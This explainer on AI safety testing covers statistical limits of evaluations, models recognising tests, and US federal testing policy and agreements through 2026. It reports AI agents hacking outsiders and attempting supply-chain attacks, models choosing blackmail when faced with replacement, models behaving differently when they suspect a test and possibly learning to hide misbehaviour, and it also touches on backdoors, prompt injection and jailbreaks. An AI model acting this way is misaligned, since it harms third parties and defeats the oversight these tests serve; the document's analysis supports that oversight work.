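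Even a bound of 0.6 percent is too optimistic, because the 500 runs consisted of 100 scenarios repeated five times each. If the scenario completely determined what the model did, all five repeats would give the same result, so there would be only 100 independent results and the bound would be 3 percent. The right bound is probably somewhere between the two, so a tester with a fixed budget usually learns more from new scenarios than from repeats.

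The calculation also assumes that the tester notices every bad event. If a grader catches only half of them, 500 runs count as 250 and the bound doubles to 1.2 percent.

A model can also pass a test because it lacks the skill to misbehave. When GPT-5.5 did not go through with an attack, its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, and less often mentioned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. A more skilled model with the same tendencies might overcome those obstacles, and OpenAI's newer models did attack more often.

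Testers need many more runs to measure rare behaviour, and developers can get them more easily because they have records of real work. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation built from more than 54,000 tasks that its own staff had given to its coding agent. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software security company Socket, reports that 34 of 54,218 runs were flagged for serious misbehaviour, or about 1 in 1,600. A test of 500 such runs would have had a 73 percent chance of producing no such flag.

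GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags on the same tasks, and OpenAI concluded that Astra was the better aligned model. In UK AISI's hacking scenarios, however, Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent of runs and Sol in 7 percent. Both results could be correct, because the tests counted different acts in different situations. OpenAI used its staff's ordinary tasks, while UK AISI set hacking challenges on which earlier attempts had already failed. A model's rate of misbehaviour depends on the mix of situations it is tested in, so the 3/*n* bound applies only to the mix that the testers chose.

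### When a model recognises the test

The calculation is invalid if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The term describes what a model writes and does, and doesn't imply consciousness.

Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of its test runs and always behaves well in those. Out of 500 clean runs, only 50 show how it acts when it takes the situation to be real. The upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour in such situations is therefore 3/50, or 6 percent, ten times the 0.6 percent obtained by counting all 500 runs. If the model recognises every test run, a clean record is compatible with any rate of bad behaviour in situations it takes to be real, and adding more runs of the same kind doesn't help.

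In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the share of tests in which a model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during an experimental OpenAI training run. Later figures vary widely. In the sabotage study by Souly and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3 percent of cases when it reasoned before answering, and an early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1 percent. Anthropic reported about 9 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 in one of its alignment tests, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). These figures come from different tests, so they do not show a trend.

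They are also likely to be underestimates, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2 percent of its hacking runs. When researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said it was an alignment test 45 percent of the time. The question may have prompted the thought, so the true figure could be anywhere in between.

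Researchers can directly measure how well a model tells tests from real use by showing it transcripts and asking which came from tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) scores models on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect sorting. Four openly available models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, so given one test transcript and one real one, they would rank the test as more test-like about four times in five. The leading commercial models also did much better than chance.

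Testers can make their tests harder for models to spot by copying the look of ordinary work, but making a high-stakes situation seem ordinary is much more difficult. Souly and colleagues copied the tools and message formats of a real coding assistant, Claude Code, and compared the results with logs of their coworkers' real work. Most models could not tell simulated ordinary tasks from the real logs, and the best guessed correctly 62 percent of the time. The sabotage scenarios still stood out, because few real users ask a coding assistant to change the values of an AI model.

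A model may also misbehave because it takes its environment to be fake. Järviniemi and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89 percent of runs. This makes it hard to predict real-world behavior from the model's 32 percent attack rate, since it might attack less often if it took the targets to be real.

UK AISI's researchers nevertheless recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence. An agent that would do harm in a simulation is dangerous if it can't reliably tell when it is in one. In the July incident, Mythos 5 dismissed a real person as a simulation, and OpenAI has found its models describing their situation as a simulation in 0.76 percent of real internal traffic.

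Evaluation awareness also makes improvements hard to interpret. Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked outsiders far less often, and Opus 5.5 never did, but these models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues could not say how much of the decline came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in another case, an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model had mentioned the possibility of a test so often.

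### Is the science ready?

Some people conclude that governments cannot yet write rules based on such tests. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, reviews a federal framework that OpenAI proposed. Khan argues that loss of control has no accepted measurement, and that the methods and metrics the proposed duties rely on do not yet exist. In her view, a duty to monitor something the field cannot define can't bind anyone.

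The research behind safety claims is also young. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists safety-case research on alignment from UK AISI, Apollo Research and others, none of which had gone through formal peer review.

Researchers also disagree about what a contrived scenario proves. In an Anthropic study, models resorted to blackmail after the researchers had closed off their other options one by one. Critics thought such scenarios pushed models into the behaviour. Lynch, one of the study's researchers, told Transformer for *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the models could always have accepted being replaced. Both points are fair. The study showed that models could choose blackmail under pressure, but it could not show how often they would do so in normal use.

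METR and UK AISI act as though the present tests are good enough to inform decisions. METR has repeatedly used its results to judge whether a model is dangerous, even when it distrusted the number. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol for capability more than for alignment because it thinks that current models' limited capability does more than their alignment to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. If so, a government can learn a good deal from autonomy tests while the less developed tests of deception and controllability improve. The effect of UK AISI's results is harder to judge because, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute shared them mainly within government and with AI companies until December 2025.

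Taken strictly, Khan's objection would also rule out testing for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, which she notes lacks agreed methods too. Governments already run those tests and find the results useful. The lack of an agreed method is a problem for a law that sets a pass mark, because a company can dispute the measurement. It matters less when a test is used as a warning. When, in 3 of 25 runs, Mythos 5 ignored an instruction not to attack, Anthropic had a fault to investigate whether or not experts agreed on how to measure it.

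Certifying a model as safe requires much more. Officials would have to decide what rate of misbehaviour is acceptable, run enough varied scenarios to rule out a higher rate, and estimate how many of those runs the model had recognised as tests. Nobody can make that last estimate with much confidence, so Khan is right about certification.

Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, proposes public, standardised tests that outsiders can check. Taylor, who helped set up the American testing center, compares today's evaluations to inspecting a computer chip at the end of the production line, when it is too late to learn which step went wrong. He answers the objection that publishing tests helps people evade them by noting that cryptographers publish their algorithms and that this improves their standards. The comparison works less well for tests of deception, because a model that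 has seen a published scenario in training may recognise it later, whereas publishing a test doesn't help a weak cipher pass it. A government could publish its methods and statistics and keep the scenarios secret.

Penalties would make the tests harder to trust. If a bad result can delay a launch, the developer has a reason to train the model until the bad result disappears. *The Evaluation Differential* cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, and wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to hide it. METR thinks a traditional test before release cannot settle whether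 they have, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

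## What hazards did United States testing policy cover from 2023 to 2025?

In October 2023 the federal government named the evasion of human control as a hazard of advanced AI models. A year later it assigned its new testing institute to examine "system autonomy", along with cyber, biological and chemical risks. In June 2025 the Commerce Department published a new list of priorities for the institute that left out autonomy. Each of these changes was a few words in a long document. Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration gave officials the power to stop a model's release in these years.

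### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), introduced the category of "dual-use foundation model". Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and can be used in a wide range of contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

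The order gives three examples of such risks. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to build or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. It might also permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

A model could meet this definition even if its developer had added safeguards. In a comment on the order for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Paul Scharre explained that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training can often change a finished model and can easily remove its refusals (CNAS, 2023).

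The evader in the third example could be a person, such as a fraudster who uses a model to hide transactions from an auditor, or the model itself, hiding its actions from its operators. The words "human control" favour the second reading, because few people would describe an auditor's checks that way. But the other two examples involve human attackers, and US AISI later adopted something close to the first reading.

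The order's definition of red-teaming is less ambiguous. It covers "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" as well as the risks of misuse, so a search for agents that stray from their tasks would count. But when Biden directed agencies to build testing tools, he named more familiar dangers. NIST's benchmarks were to focus on harmful capabilities, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Department of Energy's tools had to cover at least nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure and energy threats.

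### A duty to report tests

The order required companies to report on their models but not to let officials test them. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting the reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Companies developing dual-use foundation models, or intending to, had to describe their training plans, security measures and red-teaming results.

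Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, four subjects had to appear in those results if the company had tested them:

- help for non-state groups in developing, acquiring or using biological weapons
- the discovery of software vulnerabilities and development of ways to exploit them
- using software or other tools to affect events, whether real or virtual
- "the possibility for self-replication or propagation"

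The last of these, self-replication, is a loss-of-control hazard, and the third is broad enough to include much of what an AI agent does. But the duty covered only tests a company had already run, so a company that had never tested for self-replication had nothing to report about it.

The order also set a temporary threshold that required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. It separately required reports on computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. Such a cluster would take nearly 12 days at full capacity to reach 10²⁶ operations.

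A company can calculate this number before training begins, but it cannot know in advance how good the model will be at deception. In practice, though, the threshold rather than the three hazards in the definition determined who had to report. A company would have had to report a large, harmless model but not a smaller one that was good at avoiding oversight.

The duty went further than testing before release in that companies had to report "on an ongoing basis", including on planned training. The government could therefore learn about a model that a company was using internally and might never sell.

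The list containing self-replication was also temporary. Once NIST issued its guidance, companies would instead report results from tests based on that guidance. US AISI's draft guidance covered only misuse, and if the final guidance had done the same, companies might no longer have had to report their self-replication tests. The guidance was still a draft when the order ended.

### The first testing agreements

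On 29 August 2024, US AISI announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had each signed a memorandum of understanding that would give it access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

The announcement names no specific hazards, referring only to research on "capabilities and safety risks" and to work "across a range of risk areas". This wording allowed officials to examine autonomy or deception but did not require them to. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding, so the companies could presumably have withdrawn if they disliked the direction of the tests.

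In late 2024, the government could therefore require large developers to hand over the results of tests the developers had designed, but it could run its own tests only on models that developers chose to share. The center has since renegotiated the agreements.

### The 2024 memorandum

The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), which Biden issued on 24 October 2024, directed the Commerce Department, acting through US AISI, to lead voluntary unclassified testing before release. The tests were to include "cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy, and other risks as appropriate". The Department of Energy would lead on nuclear risks.

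A later paragraph sets a specific task. Within 180 days, and if companies cooperated, the institute was to seek to test at least two frontier models before their release. Staff would assess the models' capabilities to:

- aid offensive cyber operations
- accelerate the development of biological or chemical weapons
- "autonomously carry out malicious behavior"
- build and release further models with these abilities, with the work done automatically
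- create other risks that the institute identified

The third item comes closer than anything else in these texts to ordering a government test for loss of control, but it covers only a capability. Testers could satisfy it by telling an agent to attack a simulated network and counting the steps it completed without help, a kind of test UK AISI later ran on Claude Mythos Preview. They would not need to find out whether the agent ever attacked anyone unasked. The list also doesn't mention deceiving operators or resisting correction. The 2023 order had named deception without assigning any agency to test for it, and the memorandum assigned testing of autonomy but not of deception.

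The final item would have let the institute add deception on its own initiative. The memorandum's introduction to risk management would also have supported this, because it refers to risks from both "deliberate misuse and accidents".

Other parts of the memorandum are worded for cases in which a person misuses AI. The National Security Agency was to build classified tests of how far AI systems could speed up cyberattacks "if misused". If any agency found that a model's capabilities "could be used to harm public safety significantly", US AISI would pass the finding and any recommended fixes to the developer. Officials would have had to stretch that wording to cover a model that might cause harm without a user. In either case, the developer would not have been required to follow the recommendations.

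### Guidance built around a malicious user

In July 2024, a month before the agreements, the U.S. AI Safety Institute published the first draft of its guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). Its subject is the risk that people will deliberately use models to cause harm.

The draft reproduces the order's definition in a footnote, including the words about evading human control. Its main text, however, changes the third hazard to "aid deception and obfuscation", which it lists as one of several ways people might misuse a model. This version covers people who use a model to deceive, and omits the evasion of human control.

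The draft's method also depends on there being someone who might misuse the model. A developer starts by writing *threat profiles*, which specify a dangerous capability, the people who might use it and the harm they might do with it. For example, a profile might pair skill at finding software flaws with a criminal gang that wants to shut down a hospital's computers. The developer then calculates uplift by estimating how much the model would help the gang compared with the other tools it could use. It also decides what level of risk is unacceptable, measures the model and adds safeguards where necessary.

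No threat profile of this kind would fit UK AISI's incident of July 2026, in which agents attacked outsiders during a test. The agents had the dangerous capability and carried out a harmful task, but the people running them did not want to harm anyone. A developer could have followed the draft carefully and covered every criminal it could think of without considering such a case.

The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), released on 15 January 2025 (NIST, 2025), narrowed the scope further. It no longer lists deception as a form of misuse. It adds appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, and a footnote excludes "risks from accidental AI harms to public safety". That exclusion would cover most cases of an agent exceeding its instructions.

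US AISI had reasonable grounds for writing about misuse alone. Guidance on one hazard can be more specific than guidance on all of them, and both drafts refer readers to NIST's general risk framework for the others. Tests for autonomy and deception were also less developed in 2024 than they are now. In addition, although Biden had told the institute to test for autonomy, the memorandum left it out of the topics for guidance to developers, which included biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, harassment and impersonation.

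### The revocation and the new list

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revocation came five days after the second draft of the misuse guidance, and it ended both the definition that mentioned human control and the duty to report self-replication tests.

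The 2024 memorandum was a separate directive and stayed in force for another 16 months. Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) states that the new memorandum "rescinds and replaces" it. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), concerns the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. Trump did not address it to the Secretary of Commerce, whom Biden had put in charge of voluntary testing.

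On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, renamed US AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directs the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These examples are the first three items on the 2024 list, in the same order, but they leave out system autonomy, which was also on that list.

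For a year, then, the presidential memorandum and Lutnick's press statement gave officials different guidance. A press statement cannot cancel a presidential memorandum, so officials who wanted to test for autonomy still had written authority. But Lutnick ran their department, and his statement did not mention the memorandum. He also complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Staff would have had little reason to think he wanted them to look for new kinds of risk.

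The word "demonstrable" may have mattered as much as the missing item. In mid-2025 a sceptic could argue that CAISI should leave loss of control alone because nobody had demonstrated it outside a contrived experiment. But officials usually demonstrate a risk by testing for it, and the argument is harder to make after the July 2026 incident.

Lutnick's statement does cover hidden misbehaviour by AI models, but only by foreign ones. CAISI was to examine adversaries' systems for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". A backdoor is a concealed response that someone has planted in a model, such as writing faulty code whenever a certain phrase appears. Finding one requires some of the same methods as finding a model that hides its intentions, because ordinary questions don't reveal either. The statement gave CAISI a reason to develop those methods, but not to use them on American models.

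### The AI Action Plan

The administration's *AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, discusses testing frontier models under its third pillar, on international diplomacy and security. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the passage in its entry *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The passage lists cyberattacks, "novel security vulnerabilities", and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. CAISI was to lead evaluations of these risks in partnership with developers, and to continue examining adversaries' systems for backdoors.

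The plan covers control in its first pillar, on innovation, as a research subject. It acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model's behaviour hard to predict and limits its use in defence. It proposes a research programme on interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), "AI control systems" and resistance to hostile inputs. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds experimental military technology, would run the programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation.

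The same passage proposes a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security vulnerabilities. It does not define "use control". In nuclear weapons engineering, the term refers to measures that prevent unauthorised use. If the drafters meant it that way, this test also concerned misuse by people.

The plan thus treats unpredictable models as a problem for government agencies that want to use them. A good research programme could still produce the tests CAISI would need for loss of control, and research was arguably the right first step while the methods were immature. But officials would learn nothing from it about a particular model a company was about to release.

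### Who saw the results

Under Biden's order, companies sent their red-teaming results to the federal government, but the reporting provision did not require the results to be published. The 2024 memorandum directed US AISI to share its findings with the president's national security adviser, other agencies as appropriate, and the model's developer. The institute also had to report to the president at least once a year on its findings, whether it had thought fixes necessary, and how adequate its methods were. The first report was due by 21 July 2025, six months after Biden left office.

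The joint American and British report on o1, published in December 2024, made some results of the voluntary tests public. Its tests of software and AI development measured how well o1 performed as an agent on technical work. They are relevant to autonomy and resemble the memorandum's item on models that automate the development of other models. The report did not cover deception or controllability, such as whether o1 would mislead its operators or ignore a correction.

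OpenAI's account of its 2025 work with CAISI disclosed security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that an intruder could have exploited. Such flaws clearly fell within Lutnick's list.

The Action Plan directed CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the findings "as appropriate". The plan also called for evaluating frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers, but did not provide for publishing those results.

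## What does United States testing cover in 2026?

In 2026 the federal government added a second process for testing AI models before release, alongside the one the Commerce Department's testing center already ran. Both are voluntary for companies and concentrate on misuse. In June the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market for 18 days, using export control law rather than either testing process. In the autumn, after AI agents had broken into real organisations, federal agencies turned to what AI systems do without being instructed. Their guidance advises companies on handling such incidents but does not provide for government tests.

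### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and NIST reported that the center had renegotiated them to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. Neither the directives nor the plan included system autonomy among the risks CAISI was to evaluate.

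Under the agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release and do research with the companies. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and staff can work in classified settings. Officials from other agencies may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. NIST expects the work to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides what to do about a bad result.

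NIST's announcement refers to "national security-related capabilities and risks" without listing them. CAISI could therefore count a model's ability to copy itself or evade monitoring as a national security risk, though the announcement doesn't require it to. NIST also didn't break down CAISI's 40 or more completed evaluations by hazard, so the total doesn't show how many, if any, examined autonomy or deception.

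### Executive Order 14409

Trump created the second process four weeks later, on 2 June, with Executive Order 14409. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he had been about to sign a nearly identical draft in late May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, campaigned against the draft overnight. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to the American lead over China.

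The testing provisions are in section 3 of the White House order. Trump gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified method of measuring models and design a voluntary framework for early access to them. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, share the lead. They must consult several other offices, including NIST, but Trump did not give CAISI a role by name.

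Clause (a) requires officials to maintain a classified benchmarking process, meaning a standard set of tests, for "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models", and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA, and others in the Department of War.

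This process is narrower than CAISI's, which also covers biological and chemical weapons, because its threshold concerns only cyber skill. A model that was good at hiding its actions from its operators but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Many models with dangerous autonomy probably would, because long network attacks require the same skills as autonomy, but the NSA would still be measuring what a model can do rather than what it tends to do.

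The law firm Ropes & Gray warns clients that, because of the secrecy, they may not know in advance whether a model will meet the threshold, and the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria, though the order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside is in a position to catch errors. She proposes that federally funded research centers such as MITRE's check the work, because they have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. These checks would add time and cost but leave the final decision with cleared officials.

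Clause (b) describes what developers may do under the voluntary framework:

- ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who receive early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

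The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days. The shorter period would make slow tests difficult. The laboratory trial with novices ran for eight weeks, so its sessions could have fitted into 90 days but not 30. The red-teaming that UK AISI plans for a model with a large jump in ability could take the full 30 days.

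Trump did not specify what officials may examine during those 30 days. A model qualifies based on its cyber skill, but the clause does not prevent the NSA or another agency with access from testing whether the model deceives its operators. However, the access is subject to conditions on use, and the framework could limit the tests to hacking.

Clause (c) bars officials from reading the rest of section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" on new models. Before the May draft, according to Lennett, some administration officials had compared the planned oversight to the Food and Drug Administration's control over new medicines. Clause (c) rules out basing such a system on section 3, but section 5 leaves intact the powers agencies hold under other laws.

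In section 4, Trump told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. Ropes & Gray thinks companies should also check whether their own agents might exceed their authorised access, and notes that the Supreme Court's narrow reading of the main computer crime law complicates the question. An agent that broke into a network unasked would fit the section poorly, because it targets someone who "utilizes AI" to commit a crime.

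Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought the order was voluntary in name only and would give officials more ways to control AI. The Commerce Department lent Thierer's view some support within ten days.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night and left its other models running.

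Anthropic said it shut off access for everyone to be sure of complying with the order, presumably because it could not quickly tell which customers were foreign nationals. The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality.

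The order's legal basis was export control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Anthropic described it as an export control order, and a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued the order, and Lutnick withdrew it on 30 June. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for the "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models, or for a "deemed export". A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The rules treat this as sending the technology abroad, so the order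 could apply to foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff.

Anthropic's statement does not identify the regulation, and the company said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a jailbreak for Fable 5 that consisted mostly of asking the model to read a set of program files and fix any flaws. After reviewing a demonstration, the company said the technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but if its description is accurate, the technique gave people trying to misuse the model almost no additional help.

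The government had already helped test Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said that American and British officials, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours on this before the launch, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. It had also warned that narrower jailbreaks would exist. The suspension therefore followed a report that arrived after release, not a failed test.

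So the US government could take a leading model off the market within hours, on cybersecurity grounds, without an AI safety law or a published test result. The department could presumably impose the same restriction before a launch, which would block a worldwide release. This would still not be a general power to stop unsafe models, because export controls regulate who receives a technology. A company that could verify its customers' nationality could keep serving Americans, and its American staff could keep using the model internally. If a model evaded its operators inside an American laboratory, there might be no export to control.

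Anthropic complied but argued that recalling a product over one narrow jailbreak would halt almost all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It also said that the government should have "the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

The government worked more closely with developers afterwards. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the two models returned. They then worked with OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. Companies had good reason to cooperate after seeing a competitor lose its best models for 18 days, although OpenAI and Google may have done so anyway.

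### The unpublished framework

Most of what is known about the voluntary framework comes from unnamed sources. A White House official told Axios that the framework was complete by the deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). Forlini, writing on 4 August after companies had met officials in Washington, described the document under review as a "current draft" and could not establish whether it was final. Her sources said Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the meeting.

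Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cites three people familiar with the discussions who said the White House did not plan to publish the framework. Trump's order requires the cyber benchmark to be classified, but it does not classify the framework or require officials to publish it.

Two details of the framework have emerged, both secondhand. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* cites reports that the framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. If so, it leaves out the models that companies are least able to withdraw if they discover a problem after release. Politico reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asked the White House to let developers continue A/B testing, in which a company tries out and compares versions of a product, without government interference, and that the White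 House agreed. Depending on the wording, this could let some users try a model before officials have examined it.

None of these reports mentions tests for deception or uninstructed behaviour. The framework may include such tests, but the order that produced it does not call for them.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. Five Democratic senators asked on 3 August how officials would classify models as security risks, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from advocates for AI policy, urged Trump to release the document. There is a reasonable case for hiding the hacking tests, since criminals could use them to evaluate and improve their own systems. The case is much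 weaker for hiding the rules on access, appeals and trusted partners, which would be of little use to an attacker.

### The White House Accord

Over the summer, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and Anthropic reported that its own models had broken into other organisations in three incidents. In response, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. That day Trump also told agencies to use "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. CAISI therefore became CAISSI.

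The signatories committed each company to four layers of checks, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes. The company must monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment (alignment is roughly whether a model behaves as its developers intend). An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently, and a board committee receives their reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

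The first layer covers cyber, biological and chemical threats, as Lutnick's list does, but it also commits companies to preventing unintended hacking or system access by their own models. That commitment concerns controllability, and it applies during training, long before a government tester would normally see the model. It covers only one kind of uninstructed act, so a model that lied to its operators without breaking into anything would fall under the broader, undefined term "alignment".

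The accord doesn't provide for government testing. According to Business Standard, the accord doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single test method. Each company finds its own auditor to assess whether the company's controls and monitoring work as intended. An auditor could do this well without measuring how often a model tries to get around the controls.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law over time. The administration has not said how it will monitor whether companies keep them, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

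### Guidance on control incidents

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued the first federal document devoted to agents that exceed their instructions, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

The agencies define an *SI control incident* as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, but the operator must have imposed them to set the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The agencies also define a *near-miss* as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not.

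UK AISI's incident of July 2026 fits this definition. Nobody told the agents to attack outsiders. The staff had not explicitly forbidden it, but the word "implicit" covers limits that any reasonable operator would take for granted. The definition applies even though the agents were trying to solve the puzzle the staff had set. US AISI's two drafts on misuse did not cover such cases.

The definition excludes an agent that an attacker has hijacked. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them (prompt injection), the agencies treat the resulting action as instructed. They treat the actions of a model with a planted backdoor the same way. This separates misuse from loss of control, though an investigator may not know at first which has occurred.

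A control incident need not involve computer security. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves physical machinery without authorisation, contacts outsiders or makes unauthorised financial transactions. The definition also covers some forms of deception. For example, an agent that altered a log to hide its actions from a monitor would have compromised a measure meant to ensure oversight. It is less clear whether the definition covers an agent that deliberately did badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, because such a test measures the model and may not count as a control on it.

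Much of the advice concerns containment. Operators should give agents only the access they need, restrict them to approved network destinations and watch for channels through which a model could copy its own weights. They should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They should also tell agents plainly what is in scope and what is forbidden, which UK AISI's staff had failed to do. Such instructions help but don't always work, as Järviniemi and colleagues found with Mythos 5.

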